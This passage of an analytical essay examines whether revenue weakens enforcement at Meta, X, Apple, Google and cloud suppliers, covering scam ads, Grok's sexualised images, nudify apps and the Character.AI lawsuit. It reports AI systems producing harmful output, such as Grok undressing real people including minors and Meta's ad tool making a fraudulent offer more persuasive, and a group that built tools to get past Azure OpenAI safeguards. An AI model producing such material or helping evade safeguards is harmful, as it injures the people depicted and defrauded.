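Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, but told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. In a Threads post reported by Lazarus, Stone also wrote that the teams had doubled their fraud-reduction goal. This could all be true. The rise from 9 to 16 percent in China was worth about $1.3 billion a year, and a cut of about a tenth in banned ads from the rest of the world would have offset it. But Meta has not published figures that would confirm such a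 cut, and it would not have helped the people whom Chinese scammers defrauded in mid-2025.

### Did money drive the retreat?

Reuters could not find out why Meta changed its strategy or exactly what Zuckerberg had said. The evidence about motive comes from smaller decisions around the same time.

Meta ended the freeze on new Chinese agencies to "unlock" revenue. According to Lazarus, about 4,000 smaller agencies that Meta had suspended came back and brought in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. Stone told Reuters that Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because of this misconduct. Reimposing it counts in Meta's favour, since the company gave up revenue once the harm was plain. But Meta had introduced the original freeze in 2023 for the same reason, so it already knew what these agencies were likely to do.

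In February 2025, managers dropped the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from the rest of the world, which the special team had nearly achieved. They decided to "maintain the % of global harm" from China instead. Stone said the aim was to put resources into the highest-risk harms worldwide. Around the same time, Meta began to pay Chinese agencies less if they brought in too many scams. This was a sensible reform, but many agencies apparently did not change their behaviour.

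In the clearest case, described earlier, an employee gave lost revenue as the reason not to punish the big Chinese agencies. Staff had found in May 2025 that 800 Chinese accounts ran $28 million of banned ads in a month, more than three quarters of it through accounts with partner protection. The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of those ads, a tenth of the total. Stone said that the numbers in the document were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts, but he gave no other figures.

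This is direct evidence that revenue affected at least one enforcement decision, and it is much stronger than an argument from incentives. It does not show that money caused the whole retreat in China, or that Meta made most of its decisions this way.

### Has Meta met its targets?

After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives agreed to reduce the share of revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. Because Meta is growing quickly, the dollar amount would fall by less than the share. At $200 billion in revenue, 7.3 percent would be $14.6 billion, about 12 percent less than the $16.6 billion that 10.1 percent of 2024 revenue comes to.

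Meta does not appear to have published its progress toward either target. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) instead says that user reports about scam ads fell by more than 50 percent in 15 months, and argues that scams undermine the trust the company's advertising business depends on. Stone had given Reuters a similar figure, 58 percent over 18 months.

The fall in user reports is the best evidence in Meta's favor because it is an attempt to measure what users experience. Fewer scams probably explain part of the fall, but people may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. Platformer questioned how much the decline showed, given how many valid reports Meta had ignored. The European Commission has since provisionally found that Meta did not give users adequate tools for reporting scam ads. The 15 months also include the first half of 2025, when revenue from banned ads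 from China was rising again. Both trends can be real, since the reports cover scams worldwide and the revenue covers all banned ads from one country.

Meta could publish an estimate of the prevalence of scam ads, as it does for violent and graphic content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent in late 2025. For scam ads, it gives only the removal figures already mentioned, 159 million in 2025, with 92 percent of them removed before anyone reported them. Meta promised more comprehensive data in future. The letter from members of the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), which Representative Amo's office had published a month earlier, also asked Meta how often it had responded to fraud complaints in each year since 2020. The answer would help to show whether Meta still ignores most such complaints.

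Figures from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation, offer a rough check on the 92 percent. Debunk.org reports illegal content to Meta under a European scheme that gives priority to reports from approved outside groups. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), Meta took down 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025 after Debunk.org reported them, and Debunk.org estimates that these pages had run about 5.9 million ads. Meta's own figures imply that only about 13 million scam ads stayed up until somebody reported them. If the two counts are comparable, Debunk.org reported nearly half of those ads. They may not be comparable, since Debunk.org's estimate includes ads for illegal gambling, and Meta may not count every ad on a reported page as reported. But it seems unlikely that one small organisation found such a large share of the scam ads Meta had missed.

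The European Commission found that millions of scam ads had been shown billions of times in the European Union, and that the risk had stayed "largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission used public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints from Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, so it did not depend on the leaked documents alone. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, ABC News reports, and pointed to the ads and the 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams that it had removed.

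### What this has to do with Meta's AI

The documents provide good evidence that Meta earned billions of dollars from abusive advertising and sometimes let that money influence enforcement. They provide almost no evidence about whether Meta also weakens the safeguards on its AI models for the sake of revenue. The 95 percent threshold, the penalty bids and the revenue limit all applied to advertisers, whatever tools they used to make their ads.

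Many of the scammers used AI. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that fraudsters used it to make fake documents in case Meta tried to verify them, and the European Commission describes AI-generated ads in which public figures appear to recommend investments. Neither is reported to have identified Meta's models as the source. Santa Clara County (2026) alleges that Meta helps to create scam ads, and Stanciuc reports that Rhode Island makes a similar claim about Meta's AI advertising tools. No court has ruled on either claim.

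Ads for nudify services involve AI more directly, but Meta's known role was again to sell the advertising space. Meta removed more than 344,000 of these ads between November 2025 and January 2026 and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies.

Scam revenue may help to pay for Meta's models. In 2025 Meta planned capital spending of up to $72 billion, much of it on AI, and Zuckerberg assured investors that the advertising business could cover the cost. The $7 billion a year from higher-risk scam ads would be about a tenth of the planned spending. But Reuters did not report any document in which a manager defended the scam revenue by saying Meta needed the money for AI.

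## When the company's own AI makes the harmful material

X's own chatbot made the harmful images and posted them on X, whereas scammers could have used any tool to write the ads described in Meta's documents. Meta could end up in the same position as X, though, because it has an AI tool that rewrites ads for paying advertisers.

### Grok's images on X

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in public posts to alter photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results in reply. X offered the feature free, with a daily limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok digitally undressed children as well as adults, put some of them in sexualised positions and sometimes showed them suffering physical harm.

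Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 9 January, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

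On 14 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI. Later that day, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also promised to stop users of X and Grok from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images are illegal, as Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) reports. Malaysia's regulators found the measures incomplete and kept their block in place.

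The limit on creating new images varied by country, which suggests that the company was trying to comply with the law rather than apply its own standard. That approach is easy to defend for a picture of an imaginary person on a beach. The limit on editing photographs, where the harm to real people was greatest, did not vary by country.

AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images made by Grok and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire". Most of these people were women, and 2 percent appeared to be minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days to 8 January. It classed about 65 percent as sexualised, which implies 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The New York Times's estimate was lower, at least 1.8 million in nine days, partly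 because it counted only images of women.

Vergnolle cites the centre for "at least 23,000" child sexual abuse images. The centre extrapolated this number from roughly 100 such images in its sample, so the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. The centre also did not examine what users had asked for, so its total of 3 million images may include pictures whose subjects consented or were already wearing a bikini. But even if only a tenth of the 3 million were abusive, Grok was posting about 27,000 abusive images a day.

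At that volume, X almost certainly noticed the abuse. People who favour common ownership argue that a single owner can see more of it, and X could see the requests, the images, the accounts that made the requests and the complaints. Much of this was public. X also had full control of the feature, but it didn't stop the edits for everyone until 14 January. By then, two countries had blocked Grok and regulators in others were investigating.

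A shortage of staff may explain part of the delay. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users, or at least 28 million users per safety employee. X had other moderators, so the ratio exaggerates the shortage. But the size of a safety team is also a financial decision, as it was at Meta.

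### What was the paywall for?

The British prime minister's office said on 9 January that X had simply turned the creation of unlawful images into a "premium service". X called paid access an "extra layer of protection", saying it could hold paying users accountable if they broke the law.

X's reason has some merit, because a payment leaves a billing record that the police can ask for. But X has a poor record of checking who its subscribers are. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly over the blue checkmarks that come with a subscription. Regulators considered the checkmarks "deceptive design" that could expose users to scams, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission objected that anyone could buy "verified" status without X properly checking who was behind the account. X is challenging the fine in court, and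 the US Justice Department has applied to support it.

The standalone Grok app is a problem for both explanations, because on 9 January it still let people generate pictures without subscribing. Anyone who wanted to avoid being identified or paying could use it.

The paywall was also unlikely to earn much. If 100,000 people had subscribed at $8 a month only to keep using the image tools, they would have paid $800,000 a month. SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, or about $267 million a month, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). The new subscribers would have added 0.3 percent to that revenue.

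But the paywall probably reduced the number of images considerably. If subscribers were as rare in January as in SpaceX's later figures, fewer than one user in a hundred could still make images with Grok on X.

These facts seem to fit a hurried attempt to get the images out of public view better than a plan to sell abuse. The restriction applied where everyone could see the pictures, and it began on the day of Ofcom's deadline. It may also have saved computing power. Revenue could still have influenced the choice, since X kept the feature for paying customers when it could have switched it off for everyone. X might reply that it needed five more days to build a filter that blocked abusive edits and allowed harmless ones. But it could have suspended all editing in the meantime, although this would have annoyed its subscribers.

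The paywall changed X's incentives, whatever X intended. A free user who makes abusive images uses computing power and brings in little revenue, so the company loses almost nothing by banning him. A subscriber paying $8 a month brings in $96 a year, so a company that cares only about money would want to be surer of the abuse before banning him. A ban does hurt a subscriber more than a free user, because he loses his subscription and has to pay again to come back, but the company collects a second fee if he does.

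Meta's penalty bids have a similar weakness, but Meta at least charged the higher price only to advertisers it suspected. X charged everyone who wanted to make a picture, even though most of them may not have wanted anything harmful.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX acquired xAI less than three weeks after the new limits and then prepared to sell shares to the public. Securities law required it to describe its main risks. In its first prospectus, it warned that it might lose access to some markets because of the investigations into abusive images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026).

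SpaceX also warned about Grok's "Spicy" mode, which allows more sexual material than the standard version. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* reports that the company said the mode could lead to lawsuits, "user or advertiser backlash" and limits on its ability to "monetize our products" in some places. Yet Musk had said in March, two months after the scandal, that Grok's image generator would allow anything permitted in an R-rated film. SpaceX evidently thought the mode was worth these risks.

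SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how damage could spread from one of the company's businesses to another. If people find material on X offensive, they may use the site less, and X may lose subscription revenue. Grok would then suffer too, because SpaceX develops it partly with posts from X. Here the company itself makes the argument that a single owner has more to lose from abuse. However, the filing also warns investors about most other things that could go wrong, and a company can recognise a risk without doing much about it.

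SpaceX set aside $530 million for litigation, according to WIRED, though only part of it was for cases about Grok. If that part was a tenth, or $53 million, it would still exceed five years of fees from the 100,000 hypothetical subscribers. The whole sum is about a sixth of the AI division's 2025 revenue. A company that had foreseen costs on this scale would have had a good financial reason to install better safeguards, even if it cared nothing for the victims.

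The profit might have come from a higher company valuation rather than from subscriptions. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, Le Monde reported in March 2026. Vergnolle accepts a version of this, and writes that Grok's safeguards were missing "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". For a company about to merge, the attention could have been worth far more than any fee for making pictures. But no court has tested the prosecutors' suspicion, and the scandal also led to investigations and blocked markets, which tend to put investors off.

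The AI division lost more than $6.3 billion in 2025, which supports two opposite guesses about its motives. It may have been desperate for users and reluctant to restrict anything popular. But its owner was plainly willing to lose money for years, so it did not need to earn a little more from subscribers that January.

### What regulators have decided

By early December 2026, almost a year after the images appeared, neither the British nor the EU investigation had produced a finding about Grok.

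| Authority | Subject of the investigation | Latest known step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom | Whether X failed to protect people in Britain from illegal content | Still open; narrowed in October 2026, with no finding of a breach |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network | Opened in January 2026; undecided in early December |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Whether X broke EU privacy law when Grok used people's personal data to make images | Opened in February 2026 |
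| California attorney general | Whether xAI broke state law | Opened on 14 January 2026; ordered xAI two days later to stop the illegal images |

Ofcom's case shows that the law can treat a company as separate parts even when its owner runs it as one. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for the purposes of this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Britain's Online Safety Act imposes duties on services where users share material with each other, such as X. Ofcom could therefore investigate how Grok's images spread on X, but not xAI, which had trained the model.

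Ofcom has other ways to find out what happened. Its researchers tested X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled. Companies must also answer its requests for information accurately and on time, and Ofcom can fine them if they don't. This gives it information about X's decisions that outside researchers don't have.

In October, Ofcom paused its inquiry into X's duties to children and concentrated on illegal content. It had found that users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X under certain conditions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that X made immediate changes when the regulator raised this. The fault was not directly related to Grok, and Ofcom has not decided whether X broke the law. X's response suggests that it can fix a specific problem quickly when a regulator that can fine it points the problem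 out.

The fine might not matter much to SpaceX. Ofcom can impose up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ten percent of X's 2025 advertising sales of $1.8 billion would be $180 million. By Gerut's figures, SpaceX's AI businesses took in that much in a little over two days in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum would be higher if Ofcom counted more of the group's revenue. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court for orders that would stop a site's revenue, by making payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it or making internet providers block it.

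The European Commission opened its investigation into how X had handled the risks of Grok on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires the largest social networks to assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered its controls adequate.

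Vergnolle uses company law and Grok's technical design to argue that Grok was either part of X or a closely related system, so X had to include it in its risk assessments. If she is right, X owned both the model and the network but left the model out when it assessed the network's risks. X wrote the reports before the scandal, but the law requires companies to look for risks in advance. The Commission has not yet decided whether it agrees with her.

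Vergnolle calls the case a test of whether Europe enforces its existing rules while the US government is pressing it to enforce them less. The delay alone is not evidence that Europe has given in, because the Commission also took two years to investigate X's checkmarks and more than two and a half to reach a preliminary finding about Meta's scam ads.

### Meta's tool for writing ads

Meta's AI can help an advertiser write an ad, and Meta then earns money by showing it. This connects the model to revenue more directly than on X, where a user could pay the same subscription however many pictures he made.

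The best evidence about how the tool treats a scam is still Jeff Horwitz's test for Reuters in November 2025. Horwitz wrote ads promising 10 percent a week, which would turn $1,000 into about $142,000 in a year, and the tool offered him ten variants. He declined them, and Meta accepted his original ads and showed them to more than 20,000 users. The test exposed two separate faults. Meta's review approved an absurd promise, which could also have happened at a company with no AI model, and Meta's model produced variants meant to make the promise more persuasive.

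An advertiser who accepts such variants can let Meta's system test them by showing each version to some users, recording how they respond, and then showing the more successful versions more often. Suppose an advertiser pays 50 cents per click and 1 percent of viewers click on the original ad. If Meta shows the ad 100,000 times, it gets 1,000 clicks and Meta earns $500. Then suppose the tool writes ten versions that average 1 percent, but the best one gets 1.6 percent. The system shows each version 1,000 times, which brings 100 clicks in total, and then shows the best one 90,000 times, which brings 1,440. Meta earns $770, and the advertiser gets 54 percent more visitors.

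Meta gains even if the advertiser has only $500 to spend, because the money now runs out after about 66,000 showings and Meta can sell the other 34,000 to somebody else.

This service is useful to an honest shop, but it also helps a scam find more victims, because the system selects whichever wording attracts the most visitors. This can happen without anyone at Meta favouring fraudsters, since the test measures clicks and not whether the offer is true. Meta's personalisation makes the problem worse. Users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because the system tries to match ads to their interests, according to internal documents described in a Reuters account reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes.

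The amounts involved could be large. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that ads bought through Meta's fully automated AI tools had reached an annual rate of $60 billion. Much of that automation chooses audiences and bids, so the figure doesn't show how much the writing tool earns or how much of that comes from scams. Nobody has published an estimate of how many scammers use the tool.

Meta could presumably add a check at little cost. It could ask the model that rewrites an investment offer whether the offer is plausible, and a return of 10 percent a week is easy to judge. Meta would lose some revenue and would sometimes refuse an honest advertiser. It might also worry that, in the lawsuits over AI-written ads, a warning from its own model would count as knowledge of the fraud. A company with a separate ad-writing business would have the same worry about liability but would not lose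 the advertising revenue.

Since the test, Meta has publicised how many scam ads and accounts it removes. Those totals don't show whether its tool would still embellish an offer like Horwitz's. In its preliminary findings on scam ads, the European Commission suggested several remedies, including checking who advertisers are, training human reviewers and sharing warnings with banks, but none was specifically about the tool that writes the ads.

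Horwitz's test is much weaker evidence of actual harm than the Grok images, which millions of people could see. It is somewhat better evidence of how revenue can shape a product, because Meta designed the tool to make ads more effective and gets paid when they work.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's 2025 rules for its chatbots permitted harmful conversations, so stricter enforcement would not have protected children. This differs from the cases of Grok and the scam ads, where critics accuse a company of failing to enforce its rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesperson called them mistaken and inconsistent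 with its policies. Reuters' sources also said that Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. This suggests that a wish to keep users interested may have influenced the rules, though it doesn't prove that it led to this one.

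## Cloud hosts and app stores that earn from abusive AI services

Apple's App Store has sold subscriptions to apps that can be used as nudify services, though nobody accuses Apple of building one. Amazon and Google provide services to websites that undress women in photographs, and neither is known to have made the models those sites use. These companies earn far less from this misuse than Meta earns from scam ads, so they are a useful test of whether small sums also weaken enforcement.

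### Nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores

In January 2026, researchers at the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". They tested dozens of the apps that came up and dozens more from a list CNBC had shared. They tried to use each app's free features to undress women in AI-generated pictures or put their faces on naked bodies. None of the women pictured exist. The researchers judged apps with no free features by the templates on their home screens.

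They found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Since 38 were in both, there were 64 different apps. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, the apps had drawn more than 705 million downloads and earned $117 million over their lifetimes.

These totals are a poor measure of how much abuse took place. Many of the apps are ordinary photo or video editors, and most of their users may never have made a nude image with them. One Polish app for trying on clothes had more than 10 million downloads. Its developer agreed that it should not produce nudes and released a fix for Android phones the same day. The researchers also counted apps that would only put a woman in a bikini. But weak safeguards seem to be common. Academics at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and could make nude images of real people with 109 of them, according to Indicator's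 *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*.

Both stores ban such apps. After CNBC asked about the findings, Apple said it had removed 28 apps and warned other developers. Google removed 31, most within hours.

The stores had not solved the problem by April. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* tested the top ten results for seven search terms in each store. Of the apps it found, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could undress women in images. Both stores suggested search terms that led to more such apps, and both sold ads for them. When the researchers searched Apple's store for "deepfake", the top result was an ad for a face-swapping app.

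Apple removed 15 apps, gave the developers of six others 14 days to fix theirs, and found no violation in another seven, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. Google removed seven apps. Neither company told the researchers what it does with its share of the revenue from apps that break its rules.

One app in Apple's store, made by a developer in Tokyo, ran on Grok. xAI's own app rejected a request to undress the test picture, but this one produced a topless image. The developer said he had "no idea" that Grok could do this, and tightened the settings. xAI had evidently put a safeguard in its own app that did not cover other apps built on Grok.

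### Could the commission be a motive?

If the stores took their full 30 percent of the $117 million, they would have earned a combined $35.1 million over the lifetimes of these apps. At the 15 percent rate for smaller developers, they would have earned half that.

Apple's sales in its 2025 financial year were $416.2 billion, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports 4Q 2025 Results* (2025). Even if Apple had collected the whole $35.1 million in that one year, it would have been 0.008 percent of sales, or about 44 minutes' worth. Apple's services division, which includes the App Store, may be a fairer comparison. Its revenue was over $109 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Apple's annual services revenue tops $109 billion* (2025), so the commission would have been about 0.03 percent of that. Google's owner, Alphabet, is of similar size, with revenue of about $350 billion in 2024.

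The apps in the April study had earned $122 million. Some of them were also in the January study, so the stores' combined commission across the two studies was no more than about $72 million. The stores also earned money from the ads, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

Even a small sum can affect a company's decision, because the threshold model doesn't depend on total revenue. The nudify app WonderSnap had earned $50,000, of which the stores received at most $15,000. A store that cared only about money would keep the app if doing so cost nothing. But a 1 percent chance of a scandal costing $2 million would be an expected loss of $20,000, which is more than the commission. Revenue this small is therefore a poor reason for a company with a valuable reputation to tolerate a nudify app.

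Inattention seems to explain the presence of nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores better than revenue does. Both companies removed apps quickly once journalists asked about them, which they would probably not have done if they were protecting the income. No internal document has become public in which their staff defend these apps because of the revenue, as Meta's staff did with Chinese advertisers. The problem also appears to have been fixable. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that researchers could easily find nudify apps in both stores in March 2026 but could no longer find them with the same searches by June.

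But inattention can be a way of saving money. Suppose a store carries 10,000 photo and video editors and can test one for $50. Testing them all once would cost $500,000, which is trivial. Developers can change an app after approval, though, and testing every editor weekly would cost $26 million a year. A store that compared this only with its commission from nudify apps, or with the fines it expected, might decide against testing. After the January study, both companies knew that their review process was missing these apps, so inattention was a much weaker excuse in April.

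The stores can also earn money from nudify services they do not list. Many of the bots that make fake nudes on the messaging app Telegram take payment in Telegram Stars, a currency that users can buy through Apple's or Google's store. The stores presumably cannot see what users spend Stars on, so removing nudify apps does not stop this income.

In May 2026, a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, accusing their stores of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic" (EPIC (2026)). The companies did profit, though not by much. The search suggestions and ads are better evidence for the coalition's case, because they show that the stores promoted the apps as well as failing to catch them.

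### Who supplies the nudify websites?

Websites do not need an app store, but they need other companies for hosting and for content delivery, which stores copies of a site's pages on computers around the world so that they load quickly. In 2025, Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify websites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, written for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Based on the sites' source code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Visitors could log in with a Google account on 53. Indicator estimated that the 85 sites earned about $36 million a year, according to Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions*.

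The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's newer survey covers 181 sites, which together had about 40 million visitors a month. Cloudflare served 104 of the sites, and 93 used a Google tool for tracking visitors.

These counts measure how much the sites rely on the big technology companies, but not how much the companies earn from them. Google charges nothing for its log-in button or the basic version of its tracking tool, and Cloudflare has a free plan. Amazon does charge for hosting, but even if the 85 sites had spent half their estimated revenue on it, they would have paid $18 million a year, less than 0.02 percent of the more than $100 billion Amazon's cloud business takes in.

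Free services can help a nudify site as much as paid ones. Google's familiar log-in button, for example, saves visitors from creating a new account and may make the site look trustworthy. Google does not charge sites for the button, so lost fees cannot explain any delay in withdrawing it.

### What suppliers can see

How much a supplier can find out about a customer depends on what it supplies.

| Service | What the supplier can easily see | What it normally does not see or look at |
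| --- | --- | --- |
| Content delivery | The site's address, public pages and amount of traffic | Pictures that visitors upload |
| Rented computers | Who pays, and how much computing they use | What the customer's software produces |
| A hosted AI model | Prompts and outputs, unless a contract rules it out | What people do with the outputs |
| A log-in button | Which site uses it, and who logs in | What users do after logging in |

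Cloud companies have good reasons not to search their customers' files. The customers include hospitals and law firms, and a search would expose private pictures. It would also produce many false alarms. Suppose one rented server in 10,000 makes fake nudes, and a scanner correctly classifies 99 percent of both guilty and innocent customers. Among a million servers, it would catch 99 of the 100 that make fake nudes and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Someone would then have to look through the private data of about a hundred innocent customers for every guilty one.

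Privacy is a much weaker excuse when a website openly offers to undress women, because the supplier can read the home page without looking at customer files. A general photo editor whose home page mentions only holiday photos is harder to judge, since the supplier would have to test it.

Cloud companies' acceptable-use rules already cover most of this abuse. Amazon's terms, for example, require customers to obey the law, as Briefly's *AI 'Nudify' Websites Are Raking in Millions of Dollars* notes. But the companies mostly wait for complaints, then either ask the customer to fix the problem or suspend the account. This works badly for fake nudes because a victim may not know which site made the picture, let alone who hosts the site. Content delivery services can make the host harder to identify, since they often hide its address.

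The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found no suggestion that the suppliers knew what these customers were doing. They could plausibly have missed any single site among millions, but they could have repeated Indicator's inspection after it was published. Later in 2025, five of the top ten nudify sites that Indicator tracked were using Cloudflare and six still let visitors log in through Google, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Some of these sites may have returned after a ban, but finding them seems to have been a low priority.

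### Would identity checks help?

Closing an account achieves little if the same person can open another the next day. Some people want cloud companies to establish who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

Identity checks could help link sites that seem unrelated. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the busier nudify sites and found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator. In one case, nine web addresses led to the same server and used the same icon. A supplier that knew who ran them could close all nine after one complaint.

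However, the operators already try to hide who they are. The registration records concealed the owner's identity for 80 percent of the 181 addresses. One of the busiest sites belonged to a company registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service were under Estonian law. A supplier that accepted the English registration without asking who controlled the company would learn very little.

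Criminals also get past sign-up checks in bulk. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a group based in Vietnam created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and legal and technical action against the group cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent. In another case, Microsoft accused two people of opening more than 580 fraudulent cloud accounts to obtain certificates that make malware look legitimate (internetcases' *Computer Crime*).

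Strict checks would also burden honest customers, including dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous. A sensible compromise might be to check only customers who rent powerful processors or attract heavy traffic. This would miss small abusers, but a site with a million visitors a month could not easily avoid the checks.

### Microsoft's suit over stolen Azure access

Microsoft has shown that a cloud company can pursue abusers aggressively, including in court. According to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*, the company discovered in July 2024 that a group of outsiders was misusing its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models. The group had collected customers' access keys, which work like passwords for software, and built tools to get around the safeguards. It then resold access, with instructions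 for making harmful images. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of these images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft sued ten unknown people in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website the group relied on. Members then began to blame each other, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to inform on others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer cases to the police (Microsoft, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025).

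This was vigorous enforcement, but Microsoft had no revenue to protect. The abusers were paying the thieves, and the customers whose stolen keys they used would presumably have refused to pay for the extra use. The group was also damaging the security of a service that Microsoft sells to large companies. A harder test would be a customer who pays his own monthly bills and uses the rented computers to make fake nudes.

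### Google and Character.AI

Google had much closer ties to the chatbot app Character.AI than a host has to an ordinary customer. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had become attached to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them.

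The 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out the history as Garcia alleged it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on LaMDA, a chatbot model, at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the start-up with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to the start-up's model, rehired both founders and gave up the note.

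Google therefore had several financial links to an app it did not own. It supplied cloud computing, held a note that could become a stake in the company, and offered the app in its store, where it could earn up to $3 a month from a $9.99 subscription. The commission was surely the least important link, since Google would need 900 million such payments to match the price of the licence deal. The licence cannot have influenced how Google treated the app before Sewell died, but the note and the cloud contract might have.

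Garcia also alleged that the founders set up a separate company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. If that is true, the separation made the conflict worse, because Google could gain from a product it had considered too risky to release under its own name and had less reason to supervise it. Google disputes this account, and told Law360 that it and Character.AI are "entirely separate" and that it did not create, design or manage any part of the app (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

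In May 2025 the court let most of the case go ahead, including two claims that matter to suppliers. One treated Google as the maker of a defective component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to Character Technologies' product and helped to build it in. Character Technologies' use of technology that Google had published would not have been enough on its own.

The other claim was that Google had aided and abetted the harm. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, and a supplier that overlooks warning signs or provides only routine services is not liable. The court thought Garcia had alleged more than that, because she claimed that Google's staff had studied the dangers of LaMDA and that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs.

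Under this standard, a company that hosts a nudify site through an automatic sign-up page would probably be safe until somebody told it about the site. The rule is fair to suppliers who could not have known, but it gives suppliers little reason to look for abuse.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the ruling "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry. He worries that a developer could be liable for any product another company builds on its model, and might then stop selling access and offer only its own apps. If so, liability would lead to more cases where the same company owns both the model and the apps built on it. He also points out that Google or Character Technologies might have dealt with the staff's concerns after 2021, but the court could not consider that possibility at that stage.

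In January 2026 Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed to settle with Garcia, so the evidence never came to trial. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court filings did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026)). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The settlement left unresolved whether Google knew the app was dangerous and whether its financial interest had affected its response.

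## Whether common ownership is the cause

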